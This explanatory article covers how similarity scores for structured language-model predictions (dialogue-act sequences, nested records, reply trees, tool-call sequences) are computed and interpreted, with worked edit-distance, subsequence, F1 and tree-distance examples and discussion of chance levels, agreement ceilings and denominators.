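# Similarity scores for structured language-model predictions: what they measure and what they do not show

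## What is compared when a structured prediction is scored

A similarity score for a structured prediction is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that expresses how close a language model's output comes to an observed or human-made original. A *structured* output has labelled parts in a definite arrangement. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue it, produce such outputs when they fill in database records, operate other software, forecast what a person will say next or simulate whole conversations. Because a structured output can be right in some parts and wrong in others, researchers often give it a graded score, average the scores over many cases and report the average as the model's accuracy. The meaning of that average depends on what the outputs were compared with and on how an uninformed guess would have scored.

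### Four examples

The simplest structure is a sequence. A dialogue act is a label for what a turn in a conversation does, such as asking, answering or thanking. *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) uses German role-plays in which every utterance has one of 60 such labels. In one role-play, a client says hello and reports that their child is taking drugs. The counsellor greets the client and asks how to help, and the client adds that the boy now has problems at school. The labels for this exchange are, in order, personal disclosure, problem description, opening, inquiry about concern, and problem definition. The model has to predict the next label.

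A nested record has fields that can contain further fields. It is usually written in JSON, a plain-text notation in which each value sits under a name. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) give a model two Wikipedia paragraphs and ask whether Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito share a nationality. One paragraph calls Ashby an American film director, and the other calls Ippolito Italian. The model has to return a list of directors, each with a name and a nationality, followed by a true-or-false field for the shared nationality and a field for its reasoning.

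Online discussions form trees, because each comment answers the original post or another comment. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,817 of them from Reddit in *ThreadBench*. In a thread about signing in to a streaming service, one user writes that the service just sends a code to their phone. Another replies that it would be easier to sign in on the phone and cast the picture to the television, and a third answers that casting lowers the picture quality. These comments form a branch three levels deep, alongside several comments that nobody answered.

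A tool-call sequence is the ordered list of calls a model makes to outside programs while doing a task. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces 145 tasks that use live public data services in South Korea. The average task takes five calls, and a model often has to look up an official code with one call and use it in the next.

### Three questions behind one number

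People use similarity scores to answer three different questions: whether a model produced a correct answer, whether it predicted what a particular person or group did, and whether its behaviour resembles real behaviour in general.

Correctness is the easiest to score, since there may be only one right answer. The two paragraphs about the directors determine what belongs in the record. Even so, a model that writes "United States" where the reference has "American" gets no credit for that field under the main measure of Singh and colleagues. Tool calls allow more variation. Kim and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right result through calls that differ from the reference, and can also make the reference call but leave the system in the wrong state. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training tool-using models, accounts for the fact that independent lookups can run in any order.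 To allow for different routes, the evaluation toolkit *AuditKIT* (2026) lists several acceptable ones and scores the model against whichever fits best. According to its description, the resulting score is an optimistic measure of agreement with a route, not independent evidence that the task succeeded.

In prediction, many outcomes are possible, but the record contains only one. After the counsellor's question, the client might have explained, objected, asked something back or left. Rudolph and colleagues describe the recorded act as one observed continuation among many valid ones. This limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Suppose four acts could follow, one with a probability of 40% and the others with 20% each. Even a model that had these probabilities exactly right could do no better than predict the most likely act every time, and it would be wrong in 60% of such cases.

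A simulated thread can be realistic without matching any real thread, so Yu and colleagues compare collections of threads on 12 properties, including reply depth, variation in comment length and the rate of open disagreement. In their example of a poor simulation, every comment is fluent, but all of them reply directly to the original post, most are similar in length, and they largely agree.

A language model can answer a question correctly and still fail to simulate how people answer it. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put about 500 questions to 2,058 people in the United States. They then gave a language model most of each person's answers and had it answer the rest as that person's "digital twin". One of the held-back questions asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, after respondents were primed with a high or a low figure. People's estimates moved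 towards the figure, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54, and the priming had no effect on them.

A model can match more individual answers than another model while representing the population less accurately. In the same study, about 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried its own risk of death, compared with 4% of the twins. Suppose that exactly 45% refuse and that nothing in the data distinguishes the refusers. A model that predicts acceptance for everybody is right 55% of the time, but its predictions include no refusers. A model that assigns refusals at random to 45% of people reproduces the true refusal rate, but it matches individuals only 50.5% of the time (0.45² + 0.55²).

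### The reference and the yardsticks

A structured prediction is compared with a *reference* structure, which many papers call the ground truth. *Exact match* gives 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. A *graded similarity score* also gives partial credit to predictions that are close to the reference. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of how models plan their tool use, reports both exact match and a graded measure, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two sequences, divided by the length of the longer one. For survey answers, Toubia and colleagues divide the size of the error by the possible range and subtract the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 0.833.

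By this measure their twins, built on OpenAI's small 2025 model GPT-4.1-mini, scored 71.72%. Is that good? The number alone cannot settle it.

The *chance level* is the average score of predictions that carry no information about the particular case. Answers drawn at random scored 59.17% in this study because many of them were near misses, which earn credit. The chance level depends on the rule used to generate the uninformed predictions (the *null model*).

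Random guessing is easy to beat, so scores can also be compared with those of a *trivial predictor*, a simple rule that uses some regularity in the data, such as repeating the last event or choosing the most common next one. The rule in Rudolph and colleagues' study predicts the labels that most often followed the last utterance's label in the training conversations. Its three guesses included the recorded act in 31.5% of cases, compared with 25.4% for GPT-5-mini, which had the last twelve turns and a description of all 60 labels but no training on the task. However, GPT-5-mini scored higher on a measure that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

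A related check is to withhold personal information from the model. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins from the same pool of people on 164 new outcomes. Twins with the full personal data scored 0.748, twins with only demographic data 0.746, and the same model with no personal information 0.734, while random answers scored 0.629. So the model achieved roughly 88% of the gain over guessing without any data on the person. The personal data did raise the correlation between twins' and people's answers from 0.080 to 0.197, but that is still weak. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to personality questionnaires and found that a user's social-media posts did not consistently improve the model's answers.

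The upper reference point is the *agreement ceiling*, the score that one real person or real record gets against another. When Toubia and colleagues repeated the held-back questions a few weeks later, people scored 81.72% against their own earlier answers. The twins' score was 88% of that ceiling, but only a little over half of the way from random guessing to the ceiling. For ThreadBench, the ceiling is 94.3%, the share of comparisons in which two random samples of real threads passed both of its statistical tests. Simulated threads therefore need not pass every time.

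The ceiling is a guide, and a model can score above it. If a person answers yes to a question seven times in ten, at random, two of their answers agree 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time. A higher match above the ceiling may only mean that the model has left out real variation. The ceiling is also different from the skill of human forecasters, which models can exceed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026), language models working from text alone named the next speaker in recorded meetings more accurately than human subjects did.

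### Partial credit or all or nothing

One argument for graded scores is that they are fairer to answers that are nearly right. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to order four items by weight.

| Answer | Order given | Exact match | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 1.000 |
| One item missing | 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Two neighbours swapped | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.600 |
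| Fully reversed | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.143 |

Exact match gives a small slip and a complete reversal the same score. The graded score separates them, but it treats a swap as worse than an omission by convention, not because of anything in the task.

Graded scores also allow finer comparisons, especially between weak models. For example, one model might get each field of a ten-field record right 50% of the time, and another 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the first model would get about one record in a thousand entirely right, and the second about six. Exact match could hardly distinguish them on a benchmark of a few hundred records, but the difference in per-field accuracy would be clear.

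Graded scores are also useful in training. A procedure that improves a model or its instructions by trial needs to detect whether the latest attempt was better than the one before, and exact match stays at 0 until everything is right. Drchal used graded scores to steer an automatic search for better instructions. On one hard ordering task, the search produced instructions that scored 0.871 on held-out cases when its reward was sensitive to order, and 0.387 when its reward counted only which items were present. Both rewards were graded, so the experiment mainly shows that a search improves what its reward measures, rather than that graded scores work better than exact match.

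The argument for exact match is that one wrong value can make a whole record unusable, as when a payment record has the right name, date and amount but the wrong account number. Singh and colleagues point out that such an error in a well-formed record can pass unnoticed into every system that relies on it. Counting correct values and counting fully correct records give very different impressions of the same model. On their overall leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has 79.8% of field values right and 46.9% of records entirely right. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview has fewer correct values than GPT-5.4 (77.3%) but more perfect records (48.4%). Its answers broke the required format more often, and the benchmark gives such answers zero for all their values, so its losses are probably concentrated in fewer records.

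Many scoring rules fall between these positions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, marked models by the rules of Vietnam's school-leaving examination, where some questions consist of four true-or-false statements. Three correct judgements earn 0.50 points rather than 0.75, and only all four earn the full point. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly and received an average of 0.884 points per question. On the 2025 history paper, it ranked at the 90th percentile of human candidates under proportional credit and at the 77th under the official rule. How much credit a partly right answer should receive depends on how the answer will be used, and can't be derived from the mathematics of the score.

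### What each kind of evidence can establish

Some consequences of a scoring rule hold for any model and can be calculated without an experiment. Under the Vietnamese rule, for example, a candidate who flips a coin for each statement earns 0.306 points per question on average. It took data to show that 17.6% of the models' answers had exactly three statements right, which is where the rule takes away the most credit.

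Drchal simulated errors by damaging 300 correct orderings in controlled ways, producing 4,639 pairs in which the extent of the damage was known. Such a test can show whether a score falls as an answer gets worse, but not whether real models make the same kinds of errors in the same proportions.

Training experiments can show cause and effect because the researcher changes the reward and holds the starting model fixed. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) rewarded a small model for writing replies that another model rated as similar to the real ones. The ratings rose, but the real replies became less probable under the trained model. Training the same model directly on the probability of the real replies raised that probability. This shows that training a simulator for a similarity score can make it worse, but we can't infer how often that happens from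 one small model and one collection of everyday dialogues.

Running several models on the same tasks can show that two measures rank them differently. On the Korean tasks, GPT-5.1 made more of the reference calls than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58.8% against 42.7%) but solved fewer tasks at the first attempt (37.1% against 46.6%). Such comparisons are only as reliable as the benchmark's verdicts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling tests, identifies their central assumption, that the automatic verdict matches the true outcome, and checks it against experts' reading of what the model did.

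Only studies that compare a model's output with real records of what people did give direct evidence on prediction and resemblance. How widely their results apply depends on whose records they use. In the counselling conversations of Rudolph and colleagues, social science students played the clients and counsellors, so a model that predicted these conversations well might do worse with people who are really in distress.

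## How sequence scores are computed

Suppose a conversation on a help forum has six turns: a question, an answer, a statement, another question, another answer and a thank-you. With one letter for each dialogue act, the observed sequence is Q A S Q A T. A model predicts Q A Q A A T. Exact match scores this prediction 0. The usual graded scores give it between 0.67 and 0.83, and changing a few settings can lower the result to 0.14 or raise it to 1. The results differ because the methods count different things, not because any of them is miscalculated.

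### Matching by position, by content and from the start

The simplest graded score compares the sequences position by position. Turns 1, 2, 5 and 6 agree, so the prediction scores 4/6 = 0.67. The number of positions that disagree, here 2, is called the Hamming distance. This score gives no credit for acts that come early or late. A model that predicted A S Q A T would miss only the opening question, but it would score 0 because every act would be one place too early. Sociologists met this problem when they began to compare careers and family histories. In *Three Narratives of Sequence Analysis*, Halpin (2013) says that position matching cannot detect similarity that is displaced in time.

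A score can also ignore order. The observed conversation has two questions, two answers, a statement and a thank-you. The prediction has two questions, three answers and a thank-you. They share five acts, which is 5/6 of the predicted acts (the precision) and 5/6 of the observed acts (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.83. It would be the same if the predicted conversation opened with the thank-you. Some studies compare sets instead of counts, as *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) does for tool calls. If each kind of act counts only once, the extra answer no longer lowers the score, and F1 rises to 0.86.

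Prefix scores count only the steps before the first error. The worked prediction gets the first two of its six acts right, so it scores 2/6 = 0.33. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* gives early steps more weight. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the prediction would score 0.61. Prefix scoring suits tool calls when each call needs the result of the one before, but it heavily penalizes a forecast that goes wrong briefly and then recovers.

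Some software for testing agents lets the user choose how to treat order. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* includes exact match among its metrics for tool calls. The documentation of ADK, Google's kit for building agents, describes a single score that can be set to exact, in-order or any-order matching. An agent that swaps two required calls fails under the first two settings and passes under the third, although the score has the same name in all three.

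### Edit distance

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Trying every possible series of edits would take far too long, so the standard method first solves the problem for the beginnings of the two sequences and then extends the solution. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i observed acts and the first j predicted acts. Building j acts from nothing takes j insertions, so D(0, j) = j, and in the same way D(i, 0) = i. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

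- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes the observed act i;
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts the predicted act j;
- D(i−1, j−1) + s, where s is 0 if the two acts are the same and 1 if they differ.

For the worked example, with the observed acts down the side and the predicted acts along the top, this gives:

| | – | Q | A | Q | A | A | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
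| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| S | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For example, the value of the cell where the observed statement meets the second predicted question is the smallest of 1 + 1, 1 + 1 and 0 + 1, which is 1. The bottom-right cell holds the distance between the full sequences, which is 2. The usual way to turn a distance into a similarity is to divide it by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the result from 1, which here gives 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

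That happens to equal the position agreement, but the two scores differ once items shift position. The forecast that missed only the opening question needs a single insertion, so its Levenshtein similarity is 0.83, while its position agreement is 0.

Two routes through the table give the distance of 2. One changes the statement to a question and the question to an answer, so the model got two acts wrong. The other deletes the statement and inserts an answer. On this reading, the model predicted the course of the conversation but missed one statement and added an extra answer. The score is the same for these two quite different accounts of what the model can do.

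The Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds a fourth operation, swapping two neighbouring items. The worked prediction stays at 0.67, but a forecast of Q A Q S A T, which has the statement and the second question the wrong way round, rises from 0.67 to 0.83 because the error now counts as one edit instead of two. *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (Ali, Dumas and Milani, 2025) uses this distance, divided by the length of the longer sequence, to test forecasts of the remaining steps in business cases. In a simulated loan process, the best average among eight staffing schedules was a distance of 0.33, or roughly one edit for every three steps, which is about the same as for the worked prediction.

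### Common subsequences and gaps

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of acts that both sequences contain in the same order, with or without other acts in between. Here it is Q A Q A T, which is five acts out of six, so the score is 0.83.

The common-subsequence score is equivalent to an edit distance without substitutions, as Studer and Ritschard (2014) set out in *A comparative review of sequence dissimilarity measures*. Every act outside the common subsequence needs a deletion or an insertion, so the number of edits here is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. The score therefore always corresponds to the "missed a remark, added an answer" reading, and the model gets credit for the second question even though it predicted that question a turn too soon.

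Four forecasts of the same conversation show how the scores differ:

| Forecast | Position | Levenshtein | Damerau–Levenshtein | Common subsequence | F1 on counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q A Q A A T (worked prediction) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A S Q A T (first act missing) | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Q A Q S A T (neighbours swapped) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
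| T A Q S A Q (order reversed) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The scores in a row never decrease from left to right, whatever the pair of sequences, provided that the first four use the longer length as their denominator. This is because each score allows every difference that the score to its left allows. Switching from Levenshtein similarity to common subsequences can therefore raise the score a research group reports for the same model, but can never lower it.

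Alignment methods, which biologists developed to compare proteins and DNA, make the choice between the two readings explicit. They place one sequence under the other and leave gaps where an act has no partner. Suppose a match adds 1 point, a mismatch subtracts 1 and a gap subtracts g. Without gaps, the worked example has four matches and two mismatches, for 2 points. With one gap in each sequence, it has five matches, for 5 − 2g points. The alignment with gaps scores higher if g is 1 (3 points to 2), and the alignment without gaps scores higher if g is 2 (2 points to 1). Dividing the higher score by the 6 points of a perfect forecast gives 0.50 when g is 1 and 0.33 when g is 2. Many versions also subtract more for opening a gap than for lengthening it, so three missing acts in a row lower the score less than three separate omissions.

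### Labels and repeated acts

All these scores compare labels that someone chose. Suppose the researchers label both answers and statements I, because both give information. The observed sequence becomes Q I I Q I T and the prediction becomes Q I Q I I T. Position agreement and Levenshtein similarity do not change. F1 rises from 0.83 to 1.00 because the two sequences now contain the same number of each act. Damerau–Levenshtein similarity rises from 0.67 to 0.83 because the sequences now differ only by a swap of two neighbouring labels.

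Finer labels can lower the scores. If the researchers separate open questions from yes-or-no questions, and the model predicted two open questions when the second was actually yes-or-no, the common-subsequence score and F1 both fall from 0.83 to 0.67.

Merging two labels cannot lower any score in the table of forecasts, since acts that matched before still match. With a single label, "turn", every forecast of the right length would score perfectly. So scores on ten labels and on the 60 labels of the counselling study by Rudolph and colleagues are not on the same scale, even if the formula is identical.

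Scores for tool calls differ in how they treat arguments, the values that a model passes to the tool. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which compares repeated runs of the same agent, applies the usual Levenshtein similarity to tool names alone and scores the arguments separately, step by step. If one run makes an extra call at the start, the sequence score drops only slightly, but the argument score then compares each call with the wrong call in the other run. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, combines tool names and arguments in one distance, which adds 1 for a different tool and 0.5 for the right tool with different arguments.

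Repeated labels raise a similar problem. The worked prediction has two answers in a row, which could come from two people or from one person who split an answer across two messages. If the researchers merge repeated labels, the prediction becomes Q A Q A T. Its Levenshtein similarity rises from 0.67 to 0.83 because only the statement is now missing, but its position agreement drops from 0.67 to 0.33 because the last two acts have each moved one position earlier.

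Merging repeated states can be attractive for life histories because ordinary edit distance ignores context. Halpin points out that AAAB is as far from AABB as from AACB, although AABB only shortens the stay in state A while AACB introduces a new state. He thinks edit distance suits coded utterances better than months of employment, because each utterance is a new event rather than the continuation of an old one. That is a reason not to merge repeated dialogue acts unless the repetition results from how the software split the text.

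### The price of an edit

Edits can also be given different weights instead of all counting as 1. For example, "You've already restarted it" is grammatically a statement but often works as a question, so a researcher might count confusing statements with questions as only 0.5. The distance for the prediction in the worked example would then fall to 1.5, and its similarity would rise to 0.75.

The penalty for each edit can be based on judgement, listed attributes of the labels or data. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) bases the penalty for leaving out or adding a tool call on the tool's importance in a network of tools, and the penalty for substituting one tool for another on how similar their names and descriptions are. These penalties distinguish between errors more finely than a flat penalty of 1, but tools with similar descriptions can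 have different consequences. For example, a tool that copies a file and one that deletes it may have similar descriptions.

A popular method in sociology sets the penalty for substituting one state for another at 2 minus the transition probabilities between them in each direction, so the penalty is low if one state often follows the other in the data. Studer and Ritschard find this questionable, because frequent transitions between two states are not evidence that the states are similar. The method would be even less suitable for conversations. If 80% of questions led to an answer and 50% of answers led to a question, the penalty for confusing the two would be only 0.7, compared with 2 for acts that never follow each other. Yet confusing questions with answers is probably theError a forecaster of conversations should be penalized for most. Studer and Ritschard propose instead to treat two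 states as similar if they tend to lead to the same later states.

Insertions and deletions also have costs, which have received less attention than substitution costs. If each costs 0.5 and a substitution still costs 1, the worked prediction scores 0.83. Some sociologists have recommended setting them at about a tenth of the highest substitution cost, which would raise the score to 0.97. Substitutions would then never be used, because a deletion plus an insertion costs only 0.2, and the carefully chosen substitution costs would have no effect. Unrelated sequences would also score too high. Two six-act conversations with nothing in common would need twelve edits at 0.1 each, giving them a similarity of 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.80.

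Very high insertion and deletion costs, by contrast, turn the measure back into position matching for sequences of equal length. Studer and Ritschard put the useful range for these costs between half the highest substitution cost and that amount multiplied by the sequence length, which is 0.5 to 3 in this example.

### The denominator

Raw edit distance can be small for short sequences even when they have nothing in common. A sequence containing only a question is one edit from a sequence containing only a thank-you, while the worked prediction is two edits from a conversation with which it shares five acts. Most scores therefore divide by one of several measures of length. The table counts each edit as 1, as usual, and changes only how the distance is converted into a score.

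| Conversion of the distance d | Worked prediction | Six acts, none in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − d / longer length | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 1 − d / sum of both lengths | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 − edits / all steps in the edit path | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 1 − 2d / (sum of both lengths + d) | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| e to the power −d | 0.14 | 0.002 |

As the right-hand column shows, dividing by the sum of the lengths gives half the maximum score to a forecast that got nothing right. Real conversations nearly always share some acts, so unrelated pairs will tend to score above the floors in that column.

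The third row also counts unchanged acts as steps. The route with one deletion and one insertion has seven steps, five of which change nothing, so the distance is 2/7. *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (Fisman, Grogin and colleagues, 2022) proves that this version obeys the triangle inequality when all edits have the same weight. This means that going from one sequence to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The usual division by the longer length breaks that rule. Q A and A Q are two edits apart, so their distance is 2/2 = 1, the maximum. But each is only 1/3 away from Q A Q, so going through Q A Q gives a total of 2/3.

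This matters when sorting many conversations into groups by similarity, though not when comparing one forecast with one observed conversation. Common grouping methods assume that the distances are consistent with one another. Elzinga and Studer (2019), in *Normalization of Distance and Similarity in Sequence Analysis*, show that with proper normalisation two sequences are close exactly when they are similar, which raw distances do not ensure.

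The last row of the table is the reward that *AgentLTL* uses in training. This reward does not depend on length, so two wrong tools give 0.14 whether the task takes six calls or sixty, whereas the usual score would be 0.67 for six and 0.97 for sixty. This may well be better for a procedure in which any departure is serious. *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning with tools, reports the raw and normalised distances side by side. Averaging either distance over many tasks involves further choices.

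When the predicted and observed sequences differ in length, the score depends on which length it is divided by, and some choices reward bad predictions. Suppose a model predicts all six acts correctly and then adds six more that never happened. The longest common subsequence has six acts, so the score is 0.50 if divided by the longer length but 1 if divided by the observed length. Dividing by the predicted length would also give a 1 to a model that predicted only "question", as long as the observed sequence contained a question. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025), which compares models' action plans with human ones, reports the difference in length separately from the Levenshtein distance and an unordered comparison.

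### Whether the counted differences matter

Anyone who uses the same labels, penalties and denominator will calculate the same score. The mathematics can also establish general facts, such as which scores can never exceed which others, but not whether missing a statement is as bad as adding an answer.

Sociologists have argued about edit distance for more than two decades. Critics objected that inserting or deleting a year of someone's career has no social meaning, whereas in molecular biology the operations seemed to resemble real changes in DNA. Halpin replies that substitution costs represent how different two categories are, and that the algorithm was never a model of how careers come about. He still accepts the critics' main demand, that researchers who use such distances must be able to justify them. His reply also applies to conversations. Assigning a cost of 1 to deleting a statement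 from a help forum conversation amounts to a claim about how much the statement matters, not a description of how the model produced its forecast.

Halpin also compared several measures on real life-history data. Most gave results close to plain position matching, with the clear exception of a method that counts shared subsequences. The distances he assigned between states often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. If the same is true of dialogue, which would need checking, papers would do better to explain their label sets and the distances they assign between labels than to defend their choice of algorithm.

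Studer and Ritschard simulated groups of life histories that differed in the order of events, their timing or the time between them, and examined how well each measure distinguished the groups. Ordinary edit distance was relatively insensitive to order. Merging repeated states made it more sensitive to order, and penalizing insertions and deletions more heavily made it more sensitive to timing. They concluded that no measure is best for every purpose. Life histories contain long stretches in one state, so the size of these effects may not transfer to conversations, but the best measure for conversations surely also depends on the purpose.

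In the worked example, the model predicted the second question at turn 3, and it came at turn 4. The forecast was right that a second question would come, which is enough for a company that wants to know how many customers will come back with another question. The timing was wrong, though, which matters for a system that must have an answer ready at the right moment.

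## How scores for trees, graphs, records and free text are computed

Edit distance also works for nested structures, but nesting allows an error that sequences do not have, in which a part is correct but attached in the wrong place. Suppose a model extracts a customer record as a tree of six nodes. The record contains a user, the user has a name and an address, and the address has a street and a city. The model gets every value right but puts the address directly under the record instead of under the user, so a program that looks up the user's address finds nothing. This output scores from 0.20 to 0.83, depending on the formula.

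### Edit distance between trees

The *tree edit distance* is the smallest number of edits that turn one tree into another. As Paaßen (2018) explains in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, the standard version has three operations:

- *Replacement* changes the label of a node.
- *Deletion* removes a node and attaches its children to its parent.
- *Insertion* adds a node, which can take over a run of neighbouring children from its new parent.

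The model's record, with the misplaced address, is two edits away from the correct record. Deleting "user" from the correct record leaves the name and the address directly under the record, and inserting "user" above the name alone then produces the model's version.

Any such series of edits pairs some nodes of one tree with nodes of the other, and deletes or inserts the rest. The pairing must be one-to-one and preserve both left-to-right order and ancestry. If one node lies above another in the first tree, the node paired with it must lie above the node paired with the other in the second. In the example, "user" lies above "address" in the reference but not in the prediction, so the two cannot both be paired. Leaving "user" unpaired takes two edits. Leaving "address" unpaired instead would take six, because its street and city also lie under "user" in only one of the trees and would have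 to be unpaired too.

The calculation resembles the table for sequences. At each step, the algorithm takes the rightmost top-level node on each side and chooses whichever of three options gives the smallest distance: deleting one, inserting the other or pairing the two. If it pairs them, it must also compare the nodes beneath them and the nodes to their left. Paaßen gives the worst-case time of the original method as proportional to the square of the product of the tree sizes, or about 100 million steps for two trees of 100 nodes, which is manageable for ordinary records.

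This method assumes that the children of a node have a fixed order. That suits tables and transcripts but not JSON, where the fields of a record mean the same in any order. If the model writes the address before the name, the ordered comparison counts two edits, as many as for putting the address in the wrong place. Sorting the fields by name first solves this problem, but doesn't work for a list of unnamed items. As Drchal notes, the exact edit distance for unordered trees is too hard to compute efficiently in general.

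### Correct fields and triples

Another approach breaks the record into separate facts, such as the path user/address/city and its value. Precision, recall and F1 work for facts as they do for dialogue acts. If c of the p predicted facts are correct and the reference contains r facts, F1 is 2c/(p + r). In a network of facts, the unit is usually a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as "Hal Ashby, nationality, American".

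The customer record contains three facts: the name, the street and the city. Because the address is misplaced, only the name is at the right path, so F1 is 2/6 = 0.33. Some papers instead use Jaccard similarity, which is never higher than F1. It divides the number of shared facts by the number of distinct facts across both records, which gives 1/5 = 0.20 here.

The table compares four possible outputs. The tree scores look only at the arrangement of the fields, not at their values.

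| Output | Tree edits | 1 − edits / larger tree | 1 − edits / both trees | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address written before name | 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Address outside user | 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Address left out | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Wrong city | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A prediction that misplaces the address scores better on both tree measures than one that omits it, but worse on F1 and Jaccard similarity. The tree measures give credit for producing the right parts. F1 counts the misplaced street and city as two missing facts and two invented ones.

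Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, tested a similar contrast by deliberately damaging tables. They compared an older F1 score, based on matching pairs of neighbouring cells, with their own score, based on tree edit distance. In one example, they moved 90% of the cells in the top row down and filled the gaps with empty cells. The column headings were no longer in one row, but F1 was still 80.3% because it ignores empty cells and compares only immediate neighbours. The tree score fell to 34.9%. In another example, they changed about 10% of the characters. F1 fell to 19.1% because a pair of neighbours counts only if both cells are exactly right, while the tree score was 93.2%.

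They regard both results as evidence for the tree score. The result for shifted headings is convincing, but the result for changed characters is less so. Six of the sixteen numbers in that table were wrong, so a score of 93.2% would badly mislead anyone who needed the numbers.

### Dividing by the larger tree or by both trees

As with sequences, the score for a tree depends on the denominator. *ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares formal mathematical statements and divides the edit distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree. *FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) does the same for logical formulas. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by the total number of nodes in both trees. In its benchmark, DSR-Bench, models build and change data structures. *LIFT* (Khaitan and Tiwari, 2026) also divides by this total to score tables that models recover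 from copied text.

Two ten-node trees with the same shape but no labels in common have an edit distance of 10. Each node of the first tree must be deleted or relabeled, which takes at least ten edits, and relabeling all ten is enough. Dividing the distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree gives a similarity score of 1 − 10/10 = 0, and dividing it by the total number of nodes in both trees gives 1 − 10/20 = 0.5.

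Two trees can differ in shape even when all their labels are identical. Suppose one is a chain of ten comments, each replying to the one before, and the other is a star, in which nine comments all reply to the first. Any two comments in the chain are ancestor and descendant, but no two of the nine replies in the star are. A pairing has to preserve ancestry, so it can include at most two nodes from each tree, the opening comment and one reply. Turning the chain into the star therefore takes 16 edits: deleting the other eight comments in the chain and inserting the other eight in the star.

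| Pair of ten-node trees | Edits | Larger tree | Both trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, no label in common | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chain and star, identical labels | 16 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

With either denominator, a forecast with the right labels but the wrong shape can score lower than one with the right shape but every label wrong. For reply threads, this may penalize a model far too heavily when it correctly predicts what people say but not whom they answer.

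Liu and colleagues explain the larger tree's size as the number of edits needed to delete all its nodes. But turning one tree into another can also take insertions, so the distance can exceed that number. Siddiqi describes his tree score as lying between 0 and 1. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe theirs the same way in *Structure-BiEval*, and they use the same denominator. But the formula can give negative scores, as the chain and the star show. Some programs may replace these with 0, which would raise the average.

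Dividing by the total number of nodes in the two trees keeps the score between 0 and 1, because deleting one tree and inserting the other never takes more edits than that. But trees that share only their shape get a high score, because changing a label counts as one edit, while deleting a node and inserting another counts as two. If changing a label also counted as two, the trees with no label in common would score 0.

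When two trees are the same size, the score that divides by the sum of their sizes is halfway between 1 and the score that divides by the size of the larger tree, so 0.60 becomes 0.80. He and colleagues report an average of 0.66 for one kind of search tree using the sum, which could be as low as 0.32 using the larger tree.

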